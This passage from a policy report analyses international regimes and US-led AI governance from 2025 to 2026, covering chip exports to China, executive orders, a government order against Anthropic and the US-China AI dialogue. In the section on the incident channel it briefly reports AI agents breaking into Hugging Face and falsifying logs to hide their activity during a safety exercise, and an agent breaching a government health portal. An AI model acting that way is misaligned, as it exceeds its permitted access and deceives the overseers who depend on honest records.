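New START had been losing its safeguards for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended the treaty to February 2026, the latest date it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but pledged to respect the caps. The Republic reports that Russia objected to American inspections at a time when Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

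In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year. The offer included no verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", but the United States had not responded when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). That day Trump called for a new and "modernized" treaty. He wants China to take part, but China refuses because it has only a fraction as many warheads as the United States or Russia.

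A week later, Wolf (2026) reported for Fox News that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. That would preserve some restraint, but neither side has inspectors to check it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two countries had agreed to keep talking and to develop a follow-on agreement, while the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations. The Council also thought both countries seemed poised to deploy more weapons. A new treaty may be harder to negotiate because the United States has cut funding for several offices that would work on it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

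The treaties limited the strongest nuclear powers for decades, which is more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved. But no limit lasted long after the United States or Russia stopped wanting it.

### American withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. He had tried to withdraw in July 2020, but the required year's notice ran past the end of his term, and President Biden cancelled the withdrawal. A notice period can therefore bind a government near the end of its time in office, but it does much less to constrain one that acts on its first day.

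Domestic law did not stop the exit either. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it required a year's notice and full payment of the current year's dues before any withdrawal. The government gave the notice but left about $260 million in dues unpaid.

The administration also reviewed American membership of all other international organisations. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 of them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) counts 31 United Nations bodies and 35 others, and describes them as contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. The list included the 1992 climate convention. The American Society of International Law reports that reviews of further organisations are continuing.

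A government can sometimes abandon an institution without formally leaving it. IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* reports that, for the UN bodies on the list, withdrawal means ending participation and funding. A law like the one on NATO can forbid a president to withdraw, but it cannot easily make officials attend meetings or negotiate seriously.

The January list of US withdrawals did not include the IAEA or the International Telecommunication Union, where the United States and China compete over technical standards. This fits a dominant power that stays in the institutions it finds useful and leaves those that mostly impose obligations on it.

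These reversals count against Ikenberry's claim that democracies make more believable promises. Open debate lets other countries see a change of policy coming, but elections make such changes more frequent. The United States is now leaving UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, for the third time, after rejoining twice under later presidents.

### What continues after a member leaves

An organisation usually survives the loss of one member. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits since 1914. It finds that governments often leave to change an organisation, that leaving tends to hurt them, and that many later return. The January list of 66 equals about 14 per cent of the 488, but the comparison is rough because many of the UN bodies have no formal membership to give up.

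In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) were sceptical of any general link between departures and an organisation's end. A draft on the same question, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, suggests that an exit can even strengthen the organisation. According to the draft, withdrawal is more dangerous when several members leave at around the same time, or when a key member leaves, such as the dominant state in a region. The American withdrawals are of the second kind. There was also a small sign of the first at the WHO, when Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too.

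So far the WHO has kept working without the United States. In May 2025 the remaining members adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics, but left one of the hardest issues, how to share samples of dangerous microbes and the vaccines made from them, for later negotiation. They also agreed to raise their dues by 20 per cent. But the United States had been the largest donor, and members set a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the WHO had first proposed. The WHO also had to cut staff.

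The WHO can therefore keep its rules and most of its members while losing some of its capacity to detect outbreaks. This is partly what Keohane expected of regimes that survive after their leader stops supporting them. However, the United States is still rich enough to pay, and an outbreak that starts there could spread to every country that remained a member.

### Enforcement and leadership

If leaders come and go, a regime might do better to rely on enforcement. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*,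 Poirier and Hoffman conclude that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties in these other fields more effective.

Enforcement explains only part of the finding. Trade treaties may succeed because exporters want them and because a country can respond to a violation by closing its own market. Governments may also accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Studies of this kind need outcomes that happen often enough to measure, so they provide little evidence on whether a treaty has lowered the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

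The review also did not compare treaties by who led them, so it cannot show that enforcement matters more than leadership. Enforcement and leadership often go together. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and the sanctions behind nuclear non-proliferation were effective in large part because countries wanted access to the American economy, so such penalties work far better against other countries than against the United States.

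The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how a leader can escape even strong enforcement. Its members can authorise trade penalties against any country that loses a dispute, including the United States, which has changed some of its policies after losing. But a losing country can appeal, and the appeals body needs judges whom all members accept. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear cases. Since then, a losing country has been able to leave a case undecided by appealing. The European Union, China and other members set up a substitute appeals body among themselves in 2020, but the United States has not joined it.

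## The arrangements on AI led by the United States

The United States can withhold AI chips and models from other countries, as well as access to its market. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent (UN News, 2026). American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

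These estimates cannot cover machines that their owners keep secret, but the gap is wide enough to make the United States the dominant power in this field. Many developing countries depend on AI that they cannot build, inspect or audit, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*.

### How control of supply becomes power

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state can turn economic ties into power over other states. Global networks tend to form around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, or it can cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman call the second power the chokepoint effect.

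One example is SWIFT, a company in Belgium that carries messages between banks. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money after September 2001. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

A chokepoint is weaker when countries have better alternatives to it. Let *L* be what a country would lose in a cut-off and *p* the yearly chance of one. The country gains by building a full substitute if the substitute costs less than *p* × *L* a year. Suppose *L* is 200 and a substitute costs 8 a year. If the country estimates *p* at 1 per cent, the substitute is worth only 2 a year, so the country keeps buying from the hub. If it then sees a neighbour lose access and raises its estimate to 5 per cent, the substitute is worth 10 a year and the country builds it.

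A leader that often uses a chokepoint for commercial or political ends may therefore lose it. If the leader later needs the chokepoint to enforce a safety rule, other countries may no longer depend on that leader.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supplies that AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* lists seven countries that signed the partnership's declaration at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories.

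Among the members, Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money to invest, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). The State Department calls the partnership "positive-sum" and denies that it aims to isolate anyone, as The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI* reports. When India joined in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that members were rejecting "weaponised dependency", according to The Tribune's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration we say no to weaponised dependency*.

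The declaration commits members to very little. In the copy that Japan's foreign ministry published with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), governments "recognize", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". They hope to coordinate their screening of investments, respond to dumping, build trusted networks and cooperate in protecting sensitive technology. The text sets no deadlines and provides for no votes, inspections or penalties. It does not use the words "risk" or "safety", and the closest it comes to either subject is a passage that calls trustworthy AI systems essential to the members' security and prosperity. The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a paragraph, absent from Japan's copy, that recalls President Trump's call for American leadership in economic diplomacy.

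In June 2026, 35 economies signed a separate statement, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", plan joint work on energy, minerals and chips, and will explore exporting AI technology together. They also want to advance open and closed models. Users can copy an open model and run it themselves, so its developer cannot withdraw it if it proves dangerous. This statement does not mention risk or safety either. If a government that signed it later proposed strict limits on AI, opponents might cite its signature.

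In Krasner's terms, these texts contain principles and norms but hardly any rules. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which the United States signs a bilateral agreement with each partner in addition to the common declaration. Bean finds few tangible results so far. The economic benefit to the United States could still be large. Members get "concierge" help in buying American AI products, but the Atlantic Council reports that foreign companies appear to be ineligible to join the export packages.

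Pax Silica probably has little direct effect on the danger from AI, though cheaper supplies would let companies build powerful systems sooner. One of its projects, Pax Pass, could eventually help with safety. This application for handling shipments of AI goods will start in Panama with $50 million of American money, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Bean thinks the app's tracking data could help governments enforce export controls on AI chips, and a safety regime that limited computing power would need similar data.

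A supply-chain agreement may leave out safety because governments deal with safety elsewhere. When the European Union signed in June, it already had a detailed AI law, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gave only economic and supply-chain reasons for joining. But the international bodies that worked on safety have changed too.

### From safety to opportunity

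In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It covered testing models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, cites a former White House adviser who said that the code drew heavily on promises American companies had made to President Biden. The United States had in effect spread its own safety standards to its allies.

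At their 2025 summit, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that never uses the word "safety". The main dangers it mentions are strain on power grids and the chance that some people will miss out on the technology. The following year, the G7 had the heads of AI companies join the leaders' talks at Évian, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

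The network of AI safety institutes followed a similar path. Britain and the United States created government bodies to test advanced models, and in late 2024 the United States announced an international network of them. Its other members included Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, France and the European Union. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. The United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

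The agency's role changed along with its name. The United States created it to examine American companies' models, and it now also protects those companies from foreign rules. The institutes kept testing, however, and Kraus found several of them working together on AI threats in 2025.

Trump's return to office explains only part of the shift. Kraus also points to competition with China, pressure from industry and AI's growing commercial success. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding European rules on general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election, and France had a promising AI company, Mistral. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty but sought exemptions for private companies, so it had not put safety above everything either.

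The new emphasis spares companies some costs and encourages more people to use AI. It probably raises the danger somewhat, because governments have less reason to share warnings or agree on common tests, though nobody has measured the effect.

### The administration's case

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, defended the change at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told delegations. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts poor countries out of the AI economy. He thought that fear had kept the world from making full use of nuclear power, and that central control in the name of safety could lead to tyranny.

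Trump's own argument is mostly about China. He said in May that he had put off an order on AI because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). There is a safety argument for this view as well as an economic one. If strict rules slowed only American companies and China took the lead, the most dangerous models would be in a country that American rules and inspectors could not reach.

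The strength of that argument depends on how much time the rules would take. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead and a safety review delays a model by one month. If the developer starts on its next model while it waits, the country is still at least eleven months ahead. If the developer has to stop all its work during each review, twelve one-month reviews would use up the whole lead. A rule against releasing untested models should therefore threaten American leadership much less than a rule that halts training. Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, writes in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that fears of safety requirements hindering AI development are overblown.

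The administration's other decisions are also evidence of how much weight it gives to its lead over China. Its decision to sell China better chips is the hardest to reconcile with its case.

### Chips for China

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and coordinated the controls with Japan and the Netherlands. In January 2025 it added a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. The Atlantic Council notes that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates objected to being placed in the middle tier, which would have kept them at least a generation behind. Trump later dropped the system.

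In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions of the rule the Commerce Department issued in January. Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers. Laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, buyers had to be screened, and chips passing through the United States on their way to China faced a 25 per cent tariff.

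Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had argued that keeping American firms out of China would help their Chinese competitors. This reasoning fits the theory of chokepoints, since a country that buys American chips has less need to make its own.

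US officials approved licences to sell more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December and May, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), from a German news site and less reliable than the American reports, gives the number requested as 3.44 million, so officials approved about a quarter. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent, which the Pentagon had already listed as linked to China's military. Three unnamed people in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* say Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

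Even after approval, Beijing held up imports because it wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, leaving about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia still reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related products to China in one quarter. If the tariff applied to the full amount, it brought the US government about $600 million.

The United States tightened its policy again in November 2026 with a rule that limits sales to data centres abroad that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The next day Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, but did not explain why. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's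 *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that it had enough other orders to make up for the loss. China promised countermeasures.

The January rule is hard to reconcile with the argument that nothing should endanger the American lead. It traded some of that lead for sales, tariff revenue and perhaps continued Chinese dependence. The November rule prioritized the lead over sales. It is uncertain how either rule affected catastrophic risk, because in the models of technology races a wider gap can make competitors more or less careful.

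### What chip controls could enforce

Chip controls could matter more for safety than either rule suggests. A government cannot easily see what software a company is writing, but advanced chips are easier to monitor because few factories can make them and large numbers of them need buildings and a lot of electricity. Supporters of governing AI through its hardware argue that chips are therefore the best means of enforcing limits on dangerous models.

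Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10 million chip-days of computing, where one chip-day is one chip running for a day. A developer with 100,000 chips would need 100 days, while one with 5,000 chips would need about five and a half years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. A government that knew the location of every group of more than 5,000 chips could demand an inspection before anyone began training such a model. This resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. The 879,000 chips that Washington approved for China would be enough for eight such 100-day projects at once.

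Four problems would weaken this method:

- *Remote use.* A company can rent chips in another country, so a record of where chips are does not reveal who is using them. The November rule addresses this problem.
- *Better methods.* If researchers found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing, 10,000 chips could do it in 100 days, and inspectors would have to watch far more sites.
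- *Copying.* Training takes many chips, but a thief who steals the finished model needs far fewer to run it.
- *Substitutes.* Denying chips to China gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply, which American inspectors could not monitor.

Selling chips to China gives a rival more computing power, but refusing to sell them may eventually end the leverage that the United States gets from China's dependence. Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200s suggests that it had already decided to reduce that dependence, so continued sales might not have preserved much leverage.

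So far, the United States has used chip controls to decide who gets computing power, not to make anyone develop AI safely. None of the January conditions required a buyer to test its models or take precautions with them. The controls also do not limit companies inside the United States, where most of the computing power is. To use chip controls to make AI development safer, the United States would have to accept similar checks on its own data centres or offer chips in exchange for precautions.

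### Voluntary review and military use

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which he had postponed in May. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. The order rules out using the review to create any compulsory licence.

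An earlier draft called for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had cancelled the first signing after several technology executives reportedly objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The 60-day cut could matter. If testers have the same chance of finding a serious flaw each day and take 60 days on average, they would find it within 30 days about 39 per cent of the time and within 90 days about 78 per cent.

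The order gives government and business more time to repair their software before criminals can use a new model to attack it. It places little burden on developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. It also describes a shift from safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen might not qualify for review.

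Outsiders also cannot judge how well the review works. Officials had until 1 August to design it, but on 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking Trump to publish the framework.

Three days after the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI, replacing one from the Biden administration. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets the goal of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Agencies must make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff without delay, buy from several suppliers, and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a move from cautious governance to fast adoption.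 The privacy group EPIC took a harsher view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

The memorandum's safety measures require agencies to test their AI systems, keep them under control and fund research on making AI more reliable. These measures also serve military advantage, because a commander cannot rely on a system that behaves unpredictably. But faster adoption gives agencies less time to find faults before they depend on the technology. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, although Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to limit AI in nuclear decisions. A classified annex may cover the subject.

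Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This requirement would stop a supplier from abandoning troops in a war, but also from switching off a model it had found to be dangerous. A week later, allied governments experienced the risk of depending on a system that someone else could turn off.

### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. The order covered people "whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own employees, and Anthropic shut off the models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

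The models were Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public that month, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity users. Officials feared that people could "jailbreak" them, or get around the safeguards that block dangerous requests. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, call the government's action the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations until then.

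Anthropic objected that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. If the company is right about jailbreaks, that is also a reason to release fewer models with dangerous abilities. However, the government's test did not match the danger very well, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak as a foreign criminal. Americans lost access only because Anthropic chose to shut everyone out.

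Two weeks later, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and it withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with officials on procedures for future models. Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. The government thus used threats to obtain some of the cooperation that its executive order had made voluntary.

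The government may have had other motives for the order. Anthropic had wanted limits on military use of its models, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. But the government also asked OpenAI, a rival developer, to restrict its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which suggests that the order was not only an attempt to punish Anthropic.

Allies took the cut-off as a warning about dependence. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut them off a "kill switch". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call". Kerry compares the reaction to that of 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led European customers to look for alternatives to American technology. He reports that some 46 countries are already funding about 135 AI projects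 of their own. Only four months before the cut-off, Kratsios had told an audience in New Delhi that American technology offered other countries a route to independence.

The shutdown probably lowered the chance of a serious cyberattack for the 18 days it lasted, and Anthropic's promises may have a longer effect. The reaction abroad could reduce safety if it leads to more teams racing to build powerful models. It could also improve safety, because governments with their own expertise could check American assurances for themselves.

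### The September accord

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in late September. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and whether they behave as intended, known as alignment. The accord mentions cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and commits companies to keeping their models from breaking into computer systems. According to the accord's text, as reported in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will have an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor to assess them and a board committee to oversee the work.

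This accord comes closer to addressing long-run catastrophic risk than anything in Pax Silica or the June order, because it covers what models might do against their developers' wishes as well as what criminals might do with them. But it is not a law. The companies will set the standards together, and there is no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

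A voluntary promise is especially weak if one careless company can cause a catastrophe. If each of the six companies has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promises, and their choices are independent, the chance that all six do is only 53 per cent. Penalties or a common inspector might raise each company's chance to 99 per cent, which would raise the chance for all six to 94 per cent. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to put the steps into law later.

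### Where safety gave way

If the United States puts advantage above safety, it would presumably weaken any protection that would deprive its companies or armed forces of something important. Not all of the measures so far fit this pattern.

| Measure | Purpose given | Economic effect | Likely effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership | Secure supplies and growth | More customers for American firms | Small, perhaps faster development |
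| New aims of the G7 and the institutes | Prosperity and wider use of AI | Less pressure for rules | Probably higher |
| H200 sales to China | Stronger American technology | Sales and tariff revenue | Uncertain |
| Limits on remote access to chips | Keep advanced chips from Chinese firms | Possible loss of sales | Uncertain |
| Executive Order 14409 | Innovation and security | Little burden on developers | Somewhat lower for cyberattacks |
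| Military memorandum | Lasting advantage over adversaries | More government contracts | Higher from haste, lower from testing |
| Order against Anthropic | Prevent misuse of two models | Lost sales and foreign trust | Lower for a short time |
| September accord | Safe technology and public trust | Some cost of audits | Lower if companies keep their promises |

The shorter review period is the clearest case of safety giving way, because the government cut testing time by two thirds after executives objected. The American institute's new duty to resist foreign regulation is another example. Pax Silica is a weaker one because nobody has shown that its founders considered a safety provision and rejected it.

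The January chip rule is a less clear case because financial and strategic advantage conflicted. Nvidia gained sales and the Treasury gained revenue, but the country gave up part of its strategic lead. In November the government reversed that choice, apparently to contain China rather than to make AI safer.

The order against Anthropic is the strongest evidence against the idea that the government always puts advantage first. It took a leading American company's best products off the market and damaged a policy of exporting American AI. But officials were responding to a danger they could imagine arising soon, that of a hostile user with a powerful hacking tool. To guard against the slower danger that companies will build systems they cannot control, the government has so far relied on the companies' promises.

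## The alternatives to leadership by one power in AI

American leadership in AI has produced voluntary promises at home and controls on what other countries can buy. It is fairer to compare this record with the arrangements governments could set up instead than with an ideal regime, beside which it looks weak. Four alternatives have some backing: an agreement between the United States and China, the United Nations, a new organisation led by China, and a coalition of middle powers, which are countries with influence in AI but no chance of dominating it. They differ in whom they bind, who can enforce them, how fast they can act and whether other countries accept them.

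### An agreement between the two leading rivals

American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in 2024, while Joe Biden was president. Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials liked the idea partly because Washington would learn something about China's advances and weaknesses from the talks.

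The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. Days later Xi visited the White House, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They planned another exchange by November.

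The American and Chinese versions agree on these points. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American terms, and *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in Caixin by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, gives the Chinese ones. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Three days later, China's foreign ministry was still calling the talks an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

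The governments differ more seriously over where the talks should lead. The Chinese spokesman wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

China's commerce ministry treats its AI talks with the United States as part of the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports. The officials in charge could therefore exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but a trade dispute could also stop the talks. The American chip rule of 16 November came three days before Trump and Xi were to meet again in Shenzhen. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued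 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but the meeting went ahead.

Recent accidents suggest that the incident channel might help keep an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack. VOA describes how, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If a similar agent broke into a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might think the United States had attacked it.

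Neither government has publicly defined an incident. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. If companies noticed 70 per cent of incidents and reported 70 per cent of those to their government, and the government passed on 90 per cent of the reports, the other side would be warned of 44 per cent of incidents. A law that made companies report 95 per cent of the incidents they noticed would raise that to 60 per cent.

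The other government also has to answer when called. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a dialogue that would go beyond emergencies. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Abiri wants the governments to take up testing before release next, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong.

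The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but sets no limits on military systems, according to Volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report that also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

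The leaders could put an agreement in writing when they wanted to. Also in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on nuclear risks. Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) found that the American and Chinese texts of that declaration differed only in how they translated Xi's title. The United States and China planned the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November.

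An agreement between the United States and China would cover the countries with about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Each could punish a breach by dropping its own restraint. So far they have agreed only to talk and to warn each other, and have accepted no limit that an outsider could check. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that this may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. On 20 November Trump proposed joint safeguards but added, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

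### The United Nations

The United Nations has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. On 6 and 7 July 2026, all 193 member states met with companies, researchers and campaigners in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Brookings, the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

The UN's 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report at the meeting. It found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. It also warned that governments may get clear evidence of a danger only when it is too late to act. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

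The ozone regime also relied on scientific assessments, but its members met regularly and could tighten the rules in response. The Global Dialogue has no such power. The General Assembly has limited it to non-military uses of AI and authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Only the Security Council can impose binding measures on unwilling states, and both the United States and China can veto them.

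Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, meaning help for countries to acquire the skills, computing power and institutions that AI requires. Most other groups ranked safety first.

This ranking suggests that a body in which every state has one vote would spend much of its effort on access to AI rather than limits on it. It does not show that governments think AI is safe. Most govern countries that build no advanced models, so their own safety rules could not prevent an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory, whereas new skills and data centres might benefit their citizens within a few years. The ranking also does not measure how strongly governments hold each view.

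An AI agreement could offer computing power to countries that accept safety checks, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accepted inspections. The United States or China would still have to supply most of the computing power.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it later that year at a summit where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, according to Brookings. Chinese officials describe the organization as a way for countries to work together on innovation, and they want its headquarters in Shanghai.

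The organisation already has one feature of a hegemon-led regime, since China started it. As host and by far the largest AI power likely to join, China will probably also pay much of the cost. Whether it gets more say than other members depends on how the members divide votes and choose officials. China has already secured such influence in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it launched in 2016. It holds about 26 per cent of the votes there, and the most important decisions need 75 per cent, so it can block them, as the United States can at the IMF.

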